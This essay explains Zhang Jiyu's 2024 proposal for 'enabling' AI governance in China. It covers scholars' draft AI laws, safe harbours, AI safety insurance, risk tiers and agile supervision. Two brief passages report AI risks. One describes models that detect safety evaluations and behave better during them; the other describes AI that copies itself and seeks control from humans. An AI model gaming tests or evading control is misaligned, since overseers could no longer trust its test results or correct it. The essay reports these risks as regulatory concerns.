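# Zhang Jiyu on the principles of a Chinese AI law

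## Zhang Jiyu and China's work towards an AI law, to early 2024

Zhang Jiyu (张吉豫) is a legal scholar at Renmin University of China in Beijing who studies how law should deal with algorithms and artificial intelligence. In 2024 Zhang proposed "enabling AI governance" (赋能型人工智能治理), meaning governance whose first task is to strengthen the capacity for safe and trustworthy AI development. The proposal came during a Chinese debate about an AI law, a single national statute that would sit above the rules ministries had already issued for particular services. China still has no such statute. Chinese legal scholars broadly agree that it should serve both development and safety, but that leaves open the harder questions of what a company must do before it may build or release a system, and who checks.

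Zhang (2024) set out the proposal in *赋能型人工智能治理的理念确立与机制构建*, which lists Zhang's affiliations as Renmin's Law School and its Future Rule of Law Institute (未来法治研究院). The Ministry of Science and Technology funded the work through a 2022 programme on new-generation AI, and the Ministry of Education through a 2022 programme for the social sciences. Such state funding is common in Chinese universities and does not make the article government policy.

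The institute, which appears in English as the Law and Technology Institute, works on the law of digital technology. Its researchers include Rui Guo. Guo's profile at Future Forum, a Chinese science non-profit, lists corporate law, financial regulation, human rights and AI ethics, and a seat on the AI sub-committee of the national body for information technology standards.

Zhang wrote about copyright and online platforms both before and after proposing a legal scheme for AI as a whole. *Jurisprudential Foundation of the Algorithmic Enforcement and Regulation of Law* (Zhang, 2022) examines the software that sharing platforms use to catch infringing uploads. *Duty of Care of Algorithmic Recommendation Service Providers for Copyright Protection* (Zhang and Wang, 2025) discusses the liability of services that recommend content to their users.

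### How China makes its rules

The National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, and its Standing Committee pass national laws. The full NPC meets once a year, while the Standing Committee meets every couple of months and passes most statutes. The State Council, China's cabinet, drafts many of the bills and can issue administrative regulations, which rank below laws. Ministries and agencies issue departmental rules (部门规章), which rank below those regulations. Each year the State Council publishes a legislative work plan listing the bills it intends to send to the Standing Committee, which publishes its own plan. Listing a bill in either plan is a statement of intent, and bills can stay listed for years. A bill that reaches the Standing Committee normally goes through three readings.

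In China, a rule's legal rank limits what it can do. Under the Administrative Licensing Law, a ministry cannot create a new kind of permit by departmental rule. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, the only new penalties its rules can create are warnings, public criticism and limited fines. Licensing dangerous AI systems, or imposing fines big enough to matter to a large company, therefore requires a law or at least an administrative regulation.

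The difference also matters in court. The lawyer Zeng Lin explained in an interview for Zhong (2026), *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？*, that judges can use the 2023 departmental rules on generative AI when they reason about a company's duty of care or the standards of its industry, but not as the direct basis for deciding who owns a copyright or who infringed it. Whether a developer may train a model on someone's novel therefore depends on the Copyright Law, which has no clause on AI training.

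### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and it matters which one a reader has in mind. The word covers testing whether a model could escape human control, keeping hackers out of a database, and preventing online content from stirring up unrest.

DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), an English translation of a draft by Chinese academics, uses both "security" and "safety" for the same Chinese word. The translators wrote "security" where they saw a concern with networks, data or social stability, and "safety" where the subject was closer to AI safety as scientists abroad use the term. Where both seemed to apply, they wrote "safety/security". For example, a paragraph on duties before release refers to "security testing" and to the "safety/security" of a system over its whole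 life.

Translators also disagree about how to translate *anquan*. In one English version of Article 4 of a second academic draft, from March 2024, the state assures the "safety" of AI, while ETO's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* has "safety and security". In the English abstract of the 2024 article, Zhang's phrase 安全可信 is translated as "safe and trustworthy". That supports reading *anquan* as safety there, though the Chinese does not rule out security.

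### From separate rules to a planned statute

China started with narrow rules. The first, on recommendation algorithms, the software that picks what a user sees next, took effect in March 2022. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, issued it jointly with the industry and public security ministries and the market regulator (An, 2023, *算法透明层次论*). Providers with influence over public opinion had to file details of their algorithms, and users gained a way to switch off personalised recommendations. Rules on "deep synthesis", meaning images, sound, video or text that software generates or alters, followed in January 2023 and made providers label material that could mislead the public.

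Seven departments then jointly issued interim measures on generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023. The measures also cover how models are made, requiring providers to train them lawfully and without infringing intellectual property.

The Personal Information Protection Law already lets people ask for an explanation when an automated decision significantly affects them, but An found the provision too general to answer the key questions. An also thought the wider set of rules on algorithmic transparency shifted between hard and soft obligations. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, also described the rules as fragmented, but their case studies of self-driving cars and financial AI were more favourable to the method. In those cases, local pilot projects grew into national standards while regulators adjusted the requirements.

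Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research body, argued for this approach in an interview for Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026). He said that separate rules fit better because AI differs so much from one industry to the next, and that a comprehensive law risks dissolving into empty principles. Court cases and local experiments can meanwhile supply the experience that a later national statute will need.

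The risks of waiting are harder to see. Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, judged China's approach strategically lenient. She argued that leniency may give Chinese AI firms a short-term advantage over European and American ones, but that it also risks a regulatory lag that could end in accidents "and even disasters". Zhi and Angela Zhang describe much the same policy, but differ over whether China will gain the experience it needs before an accident happens. The record up to 2024 could not settle that question.

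In June 2023 the State Council listed a draft AI law in its legislative plan for the year, among the bills it was preparing to send to the Standing Committee. By May 2026 the entry had become "comprehensive legislation" for AI's healthy development. The government published no text in 2023, but academics wrote their own drafts.

### The model law of August 2023

Two scholars' drafts, which are model statutes with no legal force, framed the debate. The earlier one came from a CASS research group that was studying China's arrangements for AI ethics review and regulation. The group signed collectively and listed no members, so the document does not show whether Zhang Jiyu helped draft it.

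It centers on a "negative list" of AI products and services that would need a government permit. Providers of anything else would only have to make a filing within ten working days of launch. A new National AI Office would run the system and draw up the list, based on how important a type of AI is to the economy and society and how much harm would follow if someone attacked, tampered with or misused it.

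A developer would need the permit before starting research and development, not just before release. The applicant would have to be a legal person established in China with a Chinese citizen in charge, and would need specialist staff, an ethics review system, emergency plans and technical means of controlling the system. The office would have ten working days for a preliminary review and 45 days for the full review, with one possible extension of ten days. The developer would have to apply again whenever a technical improvement, a new use or a new group of users changed the risks. This requirement could matter more than the original permit for a company that updates its models every few weeks.

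The text does not include the list, so it is impossible to tell how heavy these requirements would be in practice. The office would publish the list six months before the law took effect and revise it periodically. If it were short, most developers would only have paperwork to do after launch, but a long list would require licences for much of Chinese AI research.

Some duties would apply regardless of what was on the list. Developers of foundation models, the large general models on which others build products, would have to set up a supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders and publish a yearly social responsibility report. Providers would have to audit their systems at least every two years. Penalties for serious violations could reach 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 4% of the previous year's revenue, far more than a ministry could impose on its own. In a civil suit, a developer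 or provider that had neglected its duties would have to pay for the damage unless it could prove it was not at fault.

The group also proposed ways to limit companies' liability. The office would keep a list of minor offences that it would not punish, and would run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which companies get reduced duties and liability. Article 69 goes furthest, because a company that broke the law could escape administrative punishment if its compliance programme passed an evaluation, and prosecutors could decide not to bring charges. This is close to a safe harbour (避风港), a rule that limits liability for those who meet stated conditions.

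The draft shows signs of haste. Its clause penalizing work without a permit cites Article 32, which covers answering questions from the public, instead of Article 24, which contains the permit requirement.

### The draft of March 2024

The second draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang Linghan, Yang Jianjun and colleagues, 2024), appeared on March 16, 2024. Its seven signatories were six academics from six universities and Cheng Ying, an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank. Zhang Jiyu was not one of them and should not be confused with Zhang Linghan (张凌寒), a professor at China University of Political Science and Law (2022), whose staff page lists Zhang Linghan as the group's lead expert and a member of the United Nations advisory body on AI.

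This group put technological innovation first in its statement of purpose, ahead of national security and individual rights, and devoted a long chapter to supporting the industry. Cities and provinces would open public data to developers, and small companies would get access to public computing power. The state would encourage insurance for AI products, including cover for harm to third parties.

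The group proposed an answer to the copyright question that the 2023 measures had left open. A developer could train a model on protected works without permission or payment if the use differed from the work's original purpose and did not unreasonably harm the owner, and if the developer marked the source conspicuously. Writers might well object that a model can compete with their books even if it was trained for a different purpose, and courts would have to decide what counts as unreasonable harm.

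People whose interests an AI system significantly affects would also gain the right to demand an explanation, reject a decision that the system made alone, and have it made again with a human taking part. Developers and providers of "critical AI" would carry special, heavier duties. Both groups therefore took a risk-based approach, with stricter rules for systems that lawmakers judge more dangerous.

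The drafts also share vocabulary. Each has the state practise "inclusive and prudent" (包容审慎) regulation, a Chinese policy principle of leaving room for new technology while watching its risks. Each puts people at the centre, and Article 13 of each calls for co-governance (共治), in which companies, industry bodies and the public share the work with government. Zhang Jiyu's article later in 2024 uses the same terms, but they are common in the field, so the overlap is not evidence that one scholar influenced another.

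Six of the seven March drafters joined Zhou Hui of CASS and one other scholar that year in a journal symposium in *人工智能法* (Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and colleagues, 2024). The editors wrote in their introduction that most scholars now favoured pressing ahead with an AI law, but that its aims, structure and specific rules were still in serious dispute.

### What Zhang had already worked out

Zhang's 2022 article on copyright starts from the traditional safe harbour rule, under which a platform is not liable for infringing material its users upload if it takes the material down once it learns of the infringement. Zhang argued that practice around the world was shifting from this rule towards checking uploads in advance. Platforms had voluntarily adopted detection software, courts had imposed heavier liability, and legislators had begun to rewrite the principles.

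In the article, Zhang described algorithmic enforcement as "essential and meaningful" but considered a bare duty to filter a poor way to organise it. Zhang argued that lawful information should flow efficiently and that the law should balance algorithmic power, public power and private rights. Zhang also wanted rules that helped the sharing and gig economies grow, and a system that society would build and govern jointly.

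One practical suggestion is a credible system for certifying who owns a work, which would give platforms more to check than a rights holder's word. Another is to use online panels to settle disputes between users and claimants. A filter alone can recognise a matching clip, but it has trouble telling whether the person who posted the clip had a right to use it.

The copyright article already contains several parts of the 2024 proposal. Co-governance appears in it by name, along with the aim of regulating in a way that lets new business develop. The whole article is about pairing legal rules with technical tools, which Zhang later made a mechanism of AI governance in general. Its stated principles and remedies do not include agile governance, AI insurance or the claim that building capacity comes before everything else.

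Zhang's treatment of the safe harbour changed most between the two articles. In 2022 Zhang was asking what should replace or supplement the existing copyright rule, which was weakening. By 2024 Zhang wanted to create a new safe harbour for AI. The copyright rule cannot simply be transferred, because it assumes that a platform does not control what its users post. Pan Jingui, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told Zhong that this assumption fails for generative AI because developers choose the training data, design the model and filter its output, and so take a substantial part in producing the content. An AI safe harbour would need some other justification, such as rewarding developers for precautions they would not otherwise take.

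## Zhang's 2024 proposal: principles and institutions for safe AI development

Zhang arrived at the AI safe harbour through a broader argument about capacity. In the abstract of the 2024 article, Zhang lists six areas that urgently need more capacity: technological innovation, risk prevention and control, corporate self-regulation, government supervision, public scrutiny, and international cooperation. Because of this shortage, Zhang makes capacity the "foremost task" of governance and proposes principles and institutions to build it.

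Only one of the six areas, innovation, is plainly about building AI. Risk control, self-regulation, state supervision and public scrutiny are about keeping it in check. A government that followed the list would therefore pay for testing laboratories and trained inspectors as well as chips, so "enabling" governance does not mean deregulation. Zhang does not rank the six areas in the abstract, so it is unclear how a government should divide its money among them.

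Zhang's conclusion needs a further premise, which the abstract does not state. A government that cannot yet tell a dangerous model from a harmless one could just as well hold back the most powerful models until it can. The missing premise might be that regulators and companies learn to manage AI mainly by working with it, so a halt would also stop the learning. Another possibility is that restricting AI also requires expertise. Under the permit system in the model law of August 2023, for instance, an office with nobody able to test a model would have to approve everything or judge applications on their paperwork. The second argument is stronger, because even people who want strict controls have reason to accept it.

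### Two core principles and four derived ones

Zhang's two core principles are that governance should be human-centred (以人为本) and development-oriented (发展导向). From these Zhang derives AI for good (智能向善), inclusive and prudent governance, agile governance and sustainable development. The Chinese wording leaves this list open.

These are principles of governance, and in the paper's abstract Zhang does not turn them into chapters or articles of an AI law. Zhang calls for mechanisms centred on the rule of law, but the Chinese word for legislation (立法) appears neither in the Chinese abstract nor among the keywords. In the same issue of the journal, Lin Huanmin (2024) addressed an AI law directly in *论人工智能立法的基本路径*. Lin wanted the law to create new types of rights and to use regulatory sandboxes to adjust the rules over time. Readers can only infer what Zhang's principles would require of a statute,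 though official documents that use the same terms give some guidance.

China's foreign ministry, in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), tied the human-centred principle to the common welfare of humanity, with social safety and respect for people's rights as preconditions. In a statute, this principle would probably mean rights that individuals can enforce, such as the right in the March 2024 scholars' draft to have a human take part in remaking an automated decision. The development-oriented principle would put duties on the state, such as opening up public data and computing power. It might also require a regulator to show that a lighter restriction would not work. The ministry linked AI for good to stopping terrorists and organised criminals from misusing the technology. A legislature would have to say which uses it bans and how far developers must watch for them.

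The *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, issued in September 2024 by the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), gives inclusive and prudent governance a fairly definite meaning. Under the framework, the authorities encourage research and applications but take "timely measures" against risks to national security, the public interest or people's lawful rights. A statute could follow this approach by allowing AI systems by default and giving a regulator the power to suspend individual systems. Agile governance would mean leaving technical thresholds to rules that the regulator can revise.

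Sustainable development is the hardest principle to define. The foreign ministry used the phrase to mean applying AI to problems such as climate change and biodiversity loss. A legislator might equally take it to cover data centres' electricity use or the long-term health of the AI industry, and each reading would lead to a different clause.

### When safety and speed conflict

Zhang gives no rule in the abstract for deciding between the human-centred and development-oriented principles when they conflict. Suppose a developer is ready to release a model in March, but its testers ask for three more months to investigate a fault that affects one answer in 10,000. The human-centred principle seems to favour waiting, and the development-oriented principle seems to favour release. Inclusive and prudent governance can support either choice.

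The closest Zhang comes to an answer is putting "safe and trustworthy" before "development". If only safe development counts, nobody could cite the development-oriented principle to defend a reckless release. But the phrase does not establish how safe a system has to be. One wrong answer in 10,000 might be tolerable in an app that suggests recipes but unacceptable in one that sets drug doses.

Other Chinese scholars have had the same trouble. In the 2024 symposium, Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and colleagues said the core aim of an AI law should be to give safety and development equal weight, and described the two as dialectically unified. This doesn't settle the March release either. Wang Yi (2026), a legal scholar at CASS, complained in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* that AI legislation had long been stuck trying to balance efficiency, safety and innovation. Wang proposes making trustworthiness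 the purpose of the law and using it to coordinate the other three. This probably doesn't help with a hard case, because a legislator would still have to decide how much testing makes a model trustworthy.

Zhang's emphasis on capacity has an advantage over a balancing formula, because greater capacity can reduce the conflict itself. With better tools, the testers in the example might need three weeks instead of three months, which would leave much less to argue about. That is a good reason to fund testing early. But it does not help a regulator who must decide on a release now with the tools available, and the conflict will grow if developers learn to build faster than inspectors learn to test. A statute would still need a default rule for such cases, perhaps that the company wanting to release the model must show that the fault is tolerable.

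### How much was already official vocabulary

Zhang's article appeared in the fifth issue of *China Legal Science* for 2024, at about the same time as the Framework. The two share a great deal of language, as this comparison with the English version of the Framework shows.

| Zhang's term | Wording in the Framework |
|---|---|
| Human-centred | "people-centered approach" |
| Development-oriented | "Prioritize the innovative development of AI" |
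| AI for good | "developing AI for good" |
| Inclusive and prudent governance | "Be inclusive and prudent to ensure safety" |
| Agile governance | "Identify risks with agile governance" |
| Sustainable development | "sustainable security", a different idea |
| Joining legal rules to technical controls | "Integrate technology and management" |
| Co-governance | "joint governance and shared benefits" |
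| Safe harbour; AI safety insurance | Neither appears among its principles |

Borrowing in either direction is unlikely, because most of these terms were older. The foreign ministry had used "human-centred", "AI for good" and "sustainable development" in October 2023. That year's measures on generative AI included "inclusive and prudent", and in 2019 a government expert committee had listed agile governance among its principles for AI.

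TC260 did not settle the order of priorities either. Its opening principles put innovative development first but also make the prevention of safety risks "the starting point and ultimate goal". The committee was more specific about risks than Zhang's abstract, listing dangers that range from biased training data to AI that acquires resources on its own, copies itself and tries to take control from humans.

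Zhang's own contribution therefore lies mostly outside the list of principles. Zhang puts capacity first and adds to the familiar vocabulary two institutions that affect who pays when something goes wrong.

### Technical controls and co-governance

Zhang names five institutions. One of them, dynamic supervision, belongs with agile governance and the later legislation. The abstract describes each of the other four in only a phrase, so the account of who would do what is again partly inference.

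Joining legal rules to technical controls would roughly mean that the legislature names a result, for instance that a model must not help anyone build a biological weapon, and a standards body turns this into a test. The developer then builds controls that pass the test, and the regulator inspects the records. TC260 listed controls of this sort, saying that developers should keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training sets, remove functions that people might abuse, and confine a service to a preset scope. The committee also wanted digital certificates for AI systems that serve the public, and a register of systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity.

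This institution mainly addresses weak risk control and weak state supervision, because an inspector can check a test result much more easily than a promise to be careful. Its weak point is turning law into tests. A rule like "no weapons data in the training set" is fairly easy to convert, but a duty to respect other people's rights is not, as the copyright filters in Zhang's earlier work showed. Engineers from the companies that must pass a test also often help write it.

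Co-governance is meant to do what the state cannot do alone. Zhang describes it as communication and collaboration among different parties. For TC260, those parties include developers, service providers and users, each with their own responsibilities, and co-governance also involves government oversight, industry self-regulation and public scrutiny. It depends on companies being able to regulate themselves and on outsiders being able to notice when they fail. It also includes international cooperation, since TC260 wanted countries to share their best practices.

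However, outsiders need information to scrutinise AI systems. To give co-governance any force, a statute would have to make companies publish test results and report accidents, and give users and researchers somewhere to complain. It would also have to define each party's responsibilities, because if the developer, the provider and the user all share responsibility for a system, each can blame the others after an accident.

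### A safe harbour and insurance

China's existing safe harbour for online platforms depends on their taking "necessary measures", which usually means removing the infringing material. Xiong Qi (2025), a law professor at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, argued in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任* that courts should extend this rule to generative AI by analogy, although the services differ from traditional hosting. If a particular prompt reliably reproduces an infringing work, the necessary measures could include changing the model's parameters. This is much less predictable than deleting a file, because a change meant to suppress one work may also affect unrelated answers.

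Pan Jingui objects that developers help to produce the content, which counts against this analogy. Zhang seems to have wanted a safe harbour designed for AI, describing it as "suitable for AI development". Zhang does not say in the abstract which conditions a developer must meet, or whether the protection extends beyond copyright to injuries and financial losses.

Others have sketched possible versions. Lin and Guan's *From Safe Harbours to AI Harbours* (2025), which deals with American copyright law, tied immunity to duties that depend on a company's role. A data supplier, for example, would have to disclose where the data came from. Xu Lei's *Experimentalist Governance* (2026) listed exemption from liability among the mechanisms that Chinese AI governance needs, along with risk management and the protection of rights. According to MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use,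 safe harbor rules* (2025), a revised academic proposal for an AI law recommended a stronger safe harbour for generative AI providers.

In any version, the legislature would set the conditions, the developer would meet them and keep the evidence, and a regulator or court would check compliance. The developer would then get protection from some or all liability. This would address the lack of innovation, since small companies could take on work that one lawsuit might otherwise end. It would also strengthen self-regulation by rewarding companies for it.

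Zhang places AI safety insurance among the "social security mechanisms" (社会保障机制), an unusual heading that suggests concern for the public as well as for developers. The developer would presumably buy the policy, and the insurer would assess the system and pay for losses. This helps control risk if the insurer inspects the systems it covers. China's Work Safety Law already provides a model, since it has required companies in dangerous industries such as mining to buy liability insurance since 2021. Insurers under that law are supposed to help prevent accidents as well as pay for them.

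The Chinese name of the insurance contains *anquan*, which Zhang's English abstract translates as "safety". A policy would have to be more exact, because an insurer would price a model's own errors differently from damage caused by hackers.

Both institutions would need a firmer legal basis than a ministry can provide. In China, only a law can change the basic rules of civil liability, and under the Insurance Law only a law or an administrative regulation can make insurance compulsory. Parts of Zhang's proposal could therefore hardly work without legislation, although the paper's abstract does not include a draft AI law.

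### An illustration: a loss of 10 million yuan

This example is invented and does not come from Zhang. A factory uses an AI model to control its boilers. The model misreads a sensor, and a boiler overheats and starts a fire that destroys a neighbour's workshop worth 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). The developer had met every legal duty by testing the model, keeping records and repairing reported faults on time. The factory had followed the instructions, so the neighbour seeks compensation from the developer.

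Without a safe harbour, the neighbour would normally have to prove that the developer was at fault, which is the general rule in China's Civil Code, and a careful developer might well win. Lawyers disagree about whether an AI model is a product. If the court treated the model as a defective product, the neighbour would not have to prove fault, though the producer could still avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on sale.

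What a safe harbour would change depends on its design:

- If it protects the developer only from fines, the neighbour's lawsuit goes ahead as before. If the neighbour wins, the developer owes 10 million yuan and its liability insurer pays.
- If it caps damages at 2 million yuan and the neighbour wins, the insurer pays 2 million and the neighbour is left 8 million short.
- If it bars the claim altogether, the developer owes nothing. The insurer owes nothing either, because liability insurance covers only what the insured person legally owes.

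The last case shows that a strong safe harbour can make an ordinary liability policy worthless to victims. The neighbour would get the full 10 million only from a policy that pays whether or not the developer is liable. China's compulsory motor insurance works this way, paying limited sums even when the insured driver was not to blame. Zhang's abstract does not specify the type of policy, though this choice matters more to the neighbour than almost anything else in the scheme.

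Suppose the law requires a policy that pays victims in full regardless of liability, and that 1,000 similar developers buy it. Each has a 1 in 500 chance per year of causing a loss of 10 million yuan. The expected loss per developer is 0.002 × 10,000,000 = 20,000 yuan a year. If the insurer keeps a fifth of each premium for costs and profit, the premium is 20,000 ÷ 0.8 = 25,000 yuan. The insurer collects 25 million yuan a year and expects to pay two claims totalling 20 million. Most companies can afford 25,000 yuan a year, but a single bill for 10 million could put a small one out of business.

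### Deterrence and unpaid victims

The scheme could make developers careless. With the same figures, an extra safety check that costs 6,000 yuan a year and halves the chance of an accident would be worth doing, because it would cut the expected loss by 10,000 yuan. A developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused would have reason to do the check, but one inside a safe harbour, paying a flat premium, would save nothing by it and would probably skip it unless the law made it one of the conditions of the safe harbour.

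A safe harbour's deterrent effect therefore depends on how good its list of conditions is. The regulator has to know which precautions work and keep the list current, which is the capacity Zhang finds lacking. Zhang outlines an answer by also proposing dynamic supervision with incentives for AI that does good. Insurance could help too. If the insurer noticed the extra check and halved the premium to 12,500 yuan, the developer would save more than the check cost. But the insurer would have to learn from very few accidents. Among 1,000 developers, the check would reduce claims from an average of two a year to one, and it could take many years to tell that difference from luck.

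The effect of a safe harbour also depends on how much deterrence lawsuits provide. Xu Rongling (2025), in *Conflicts and corrections in the attribution logic of tort liability legislation for artificial intelligence*, argued that AI risks involve severe damage, that those responsible are likely to escape being sued, and that information about the risks is hard to get. If so, a safe harbour gives up less deterrence than it seems to, and regulators have to do most of the work of deterrence anyway.

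Xu's main argument is less favourable to a broad safe harbour. Xu thought a system's risk level should not decide who owes damages, because this confuses administrative law, which protects the public interest, with tort law, which protects the person harmed. By the same reasoning, following a regulator's checklist could properly spare the developer a fine but should not by itself defeat the neighbour's claim. A safe harbour limited to fines would fit this distinction, but it would encourage innovation less than a broad one, since a lawsuit could still ruin a small, uninsured developer.

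For victims, the greatest danger is probably that many losses happen at once. The premium calculation treats the 1,000 developers as separate risks, but many of them may have built on the same foundation model. If one flaw in that model caused 50 such fires in a year, claims would reach 500 million yuan, or twenty years of premiums. No insurer could promise to pay that out of this pool. An insurer would have to limit its payments, buy cover from other insurers, or ask the state to guarantee the rest, which would leave taxpayers with part of the risk.

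## Risk tiers, agile governance and Chinese AI legislation since 2024

Safe harbours and insurance premiums both depend on someone judging how dangerous an AI system is. Under risk-based regulation, which both early scholars' drafts adopted, lawmakers make that judgement in advance by sorting systems or their uses into classes with lighter or heavier duties. Agile governance (敏捷治理), one of Zhang's principles, means that regulators revise the rules quickly and repeatedly as technology and evidence change. Zhang's view of risk classes is undocumented. The abstract of Zhang's 2024 article does not mention them, and Zhang's 2025 article with Wang is about copyright.

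### The EU's risk tiers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the best-known risk-based law. It classifies AI mostly by what people use it for.

| Tier | Examples | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | Social scoring, harmful manipulation | Nobody may sell or use AI for this |
| High risk | Screening job applicants, marking exams, scoring credit | Risk management, suitable data, logs, human oversight and a conformity check before sale |
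| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI or its output |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | No new duties |

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which have no single use. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses a systemic risk, and the developer must test such a model for dangers and report serious incidents. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so legislators added them during the negotiations.

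The Act applies in stages. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices in August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards companies needed were late. The delay supports Zhang's argument about capacity, since a legislature can classify a system as high-risk long before there is an agreed way to test it.

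### Agile governance in China

The World Economic Forum introduced the term "agile governance" in a white paper of January 2018. According to Hua, in *Agile Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China*, the Forum defined it as "adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable policy-making" that governments increasingly share with others. The approach is meant to solve the "pacing problem", in which AI develops faster than legislators draft and amend laws.

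The Forum's definition of agile governance contains much of Zhang's list, including human-centred and sustainable governance and the idea behind co-governance. Zhang lists agile governance separately, so Zhang probably uses the term more narrowly, to mean something close to frequent revision.

Xue Lan of Tsinghua University helped to develop the Chinese concept of agile governance and chaired the expert committee that adopted it as a principle in 2019. In *Agile Governance* (2026), an episode of the Sinica podcast, Xue traced the concept through China's AI regulation since the national plan of 2017. By 2025 the government was pairing it with risk tiers. A white paper on national security that May called for both agile governance and "tiered management" of AI, according to AI Safety in China (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI.

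Zhang Linghan's *Progressive AI regulation* (2026) describes how, in practice, regulators wait until an application causes a concrete problem, write a rule for it, and build on that rule later. For instance, they first required labels on synthetic content in the 2022 rules on deep synthesis, then issued separate labelling measures and national standards in 2025. So China's regulators have been agile mainly by adding rules rather than replacing old ones. This may partly explain why scholars complain that the rules are fragmented.

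### Certainty and fit

Fixed risk tiers let a company know its duties before it spends money. A start-up that needs 18 months to build and test a tool that reads X-rays, for example, can plan for the required tests from the first day if the law already classes such tools as high-risk. If a regulator could move the tool into that class in month 15, the start-up might have to repeat much of its work. But a fixed list goes out of date, as the EU found with general-purpose models.

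Lawmakers can combine risk tiers with agile governance by fixing in the statute what each tier requires and letting a regulator revise which systems belong to it. The EU does some of this, because the Commission can add uses to the high-risk list without a new law if they fall within areas the Act already covers. In China, the CASS group behind the 2023 model law published a third version in March 2025. This version kept licences for high-risk uses and added a requirement that the government assess existing rules and change or repeal those that hinder innovation or compromise safety, according to AI Safety in China (2025).

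Dai Xin of Peking University told Legal Daily that the law should concentrate on a framework that settles who decides each question and by what procedure. The start-up would then know who could reclassify its tool and how, but not whether they would, so it would still need a notice period before any change took effect.

### Zhang's dynamic supervision

Zhang calls for "agile and interactive" dynamic supervision that gives developers an incentive to produce AI for good. Zhang does not specify in the paper's abstract what regulators would observe, how a company's duties would change, or what a company would gain. "Interactive" suggests that regulators and companies would exchange information regularly. Such supervision could be used to move systems between risk tiers, or it could work without tiers.

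Guidelines issued by the standards committee TC260 in September 2025 show what agile governance might involve. Under them, a provider monitors its model's inputs, outputs and parameters, sorts incidents into four levels of severity, and notifies regulators of significant ones (AI Safety in China, 2025). A regulator with this information could demand more testing after a serious incident and less after a long period without one.

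In May 2025, Zhang Linghan and He Jiaxin proposed rewarding some developers of open-source AI by exempting them from certain duties, such as registering their algorithms. To qualify, a developer would have to stay non-profit, publish its data sources and risk assessments, and fix flaws that users report. The proposal makes clear what developers would gain and what they would have to do, but a company that charges for its model might get nothing.

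Rewarding clean records also gives companies a reason to hide accidents. The CASS group's third draft would help because it protects whistleblowers and requires official channels for their reports. A regulator could also punish concealment more heavily than the accident itself.

Test results can also mislead. According to AI Safety in China, researchers at Fudan University found that AI models sometimes detect a safety evaluation and behave more safely during it, and that more capable models are more prone to this. If regulators relaxed a developer's duties because of good test results, they might be most lenient towards the models best at detecting tests, so they would also need evidence from ordinary use.

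Ling Bin and Ma Runyi (2025), in *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管*, called the EU's approach "parental" control and described Chinese and British regulators as "partners" of the industry. Zhang's interactive supervision fits the "partner" label fairly well. A regulator that works as a partner learns more than one that inspects from a distance, but may also be slower to punish.

### Can lawmakers rank the dangers in advance?

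Huang Hai and Wang Shuai (2024) argued for EU-style grading in *人工智能去风险原则下的分级治理*, in the journal 人权法学 (Human Rights Law). They argued that China had the idea of grading AI but no detailed rules for doing it. They wanted a dedicated AI law to bring the scattered standards together and match each class of AI with duties before, during and after its use. Their guiding principle was proportionality, under which the state should restrict people no more than its purpose requires. They also wanted a regulatory sandbox for small companies.

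In a 2024 article, Lin Huanmin rejected risk management as the obvious basis for an AI law, arguing that risks are hard to assess and classify and that the approach lets harm happen. The second objection presumably means that a system in a permitted class can still injure someone, and that its classification does nothing for that person. The new rights Lin proposed would apply in any class, and courts could weigh them differently in a hospital than on a shopping site. However, a right to compensation is worth little when the harm is too large for any company to pay for, which is when checks before release matter most.

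Lin and the two advocates of grading all want sandboxes, but sandboxes do not settle their disagreement over grading, because the operator still has to decide which experiments are too dangerous to admit.

Sun Xiaoxia (2026), a law professor at Zhejiang University, objects to building a law around lists of risks. In *中國人工智能立法*, an essay in the June issue of *Twenty-First Century* (二十一世紀), Sun separates what a system can do (能) from how well it understands and judges (智), and attributes much of the danger to a mismatch between these and the task (事). For example, a highly autonomous system that cannot explain its decisions does limited harm in a game but may do a lot in a courtroom.

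Sun therefore wants duties to depend on a system's stage of development as well as its use. The essay sets out four stages, from weak ability and weak judgement to the integration of both. Sun thinks the EU Act neglects these stages and so may regulate immature systems too heavily and highly autonomous ones too lightly.

Sun's proposal would be difficult to administer. It would judge a system by its reasoning, explanations, ability to transfer knowledge to a new field, and ability to correct itself, but Sun concedes that the standard for "judgement" is vague. Regulators would also have to measure judgement again after every major update. Sun also sorts fields into four types, with strict safety standards for medicine and driving and more freedom for media and industry. These types look like another set of tiers.

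Sun also argues that people who fear AI imagine bias, unemployment, privacy leaks and superintelligence arriving together, although several risks are less likely to occur together than any one of them alone. The point about probability is correct, but a regulator usually needs to know the chance that at least one risk will occur. If ten independent risks each have a 10% chance of occurring, the chance that all ten occur is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. The chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, which makes it sensible to list the risks.

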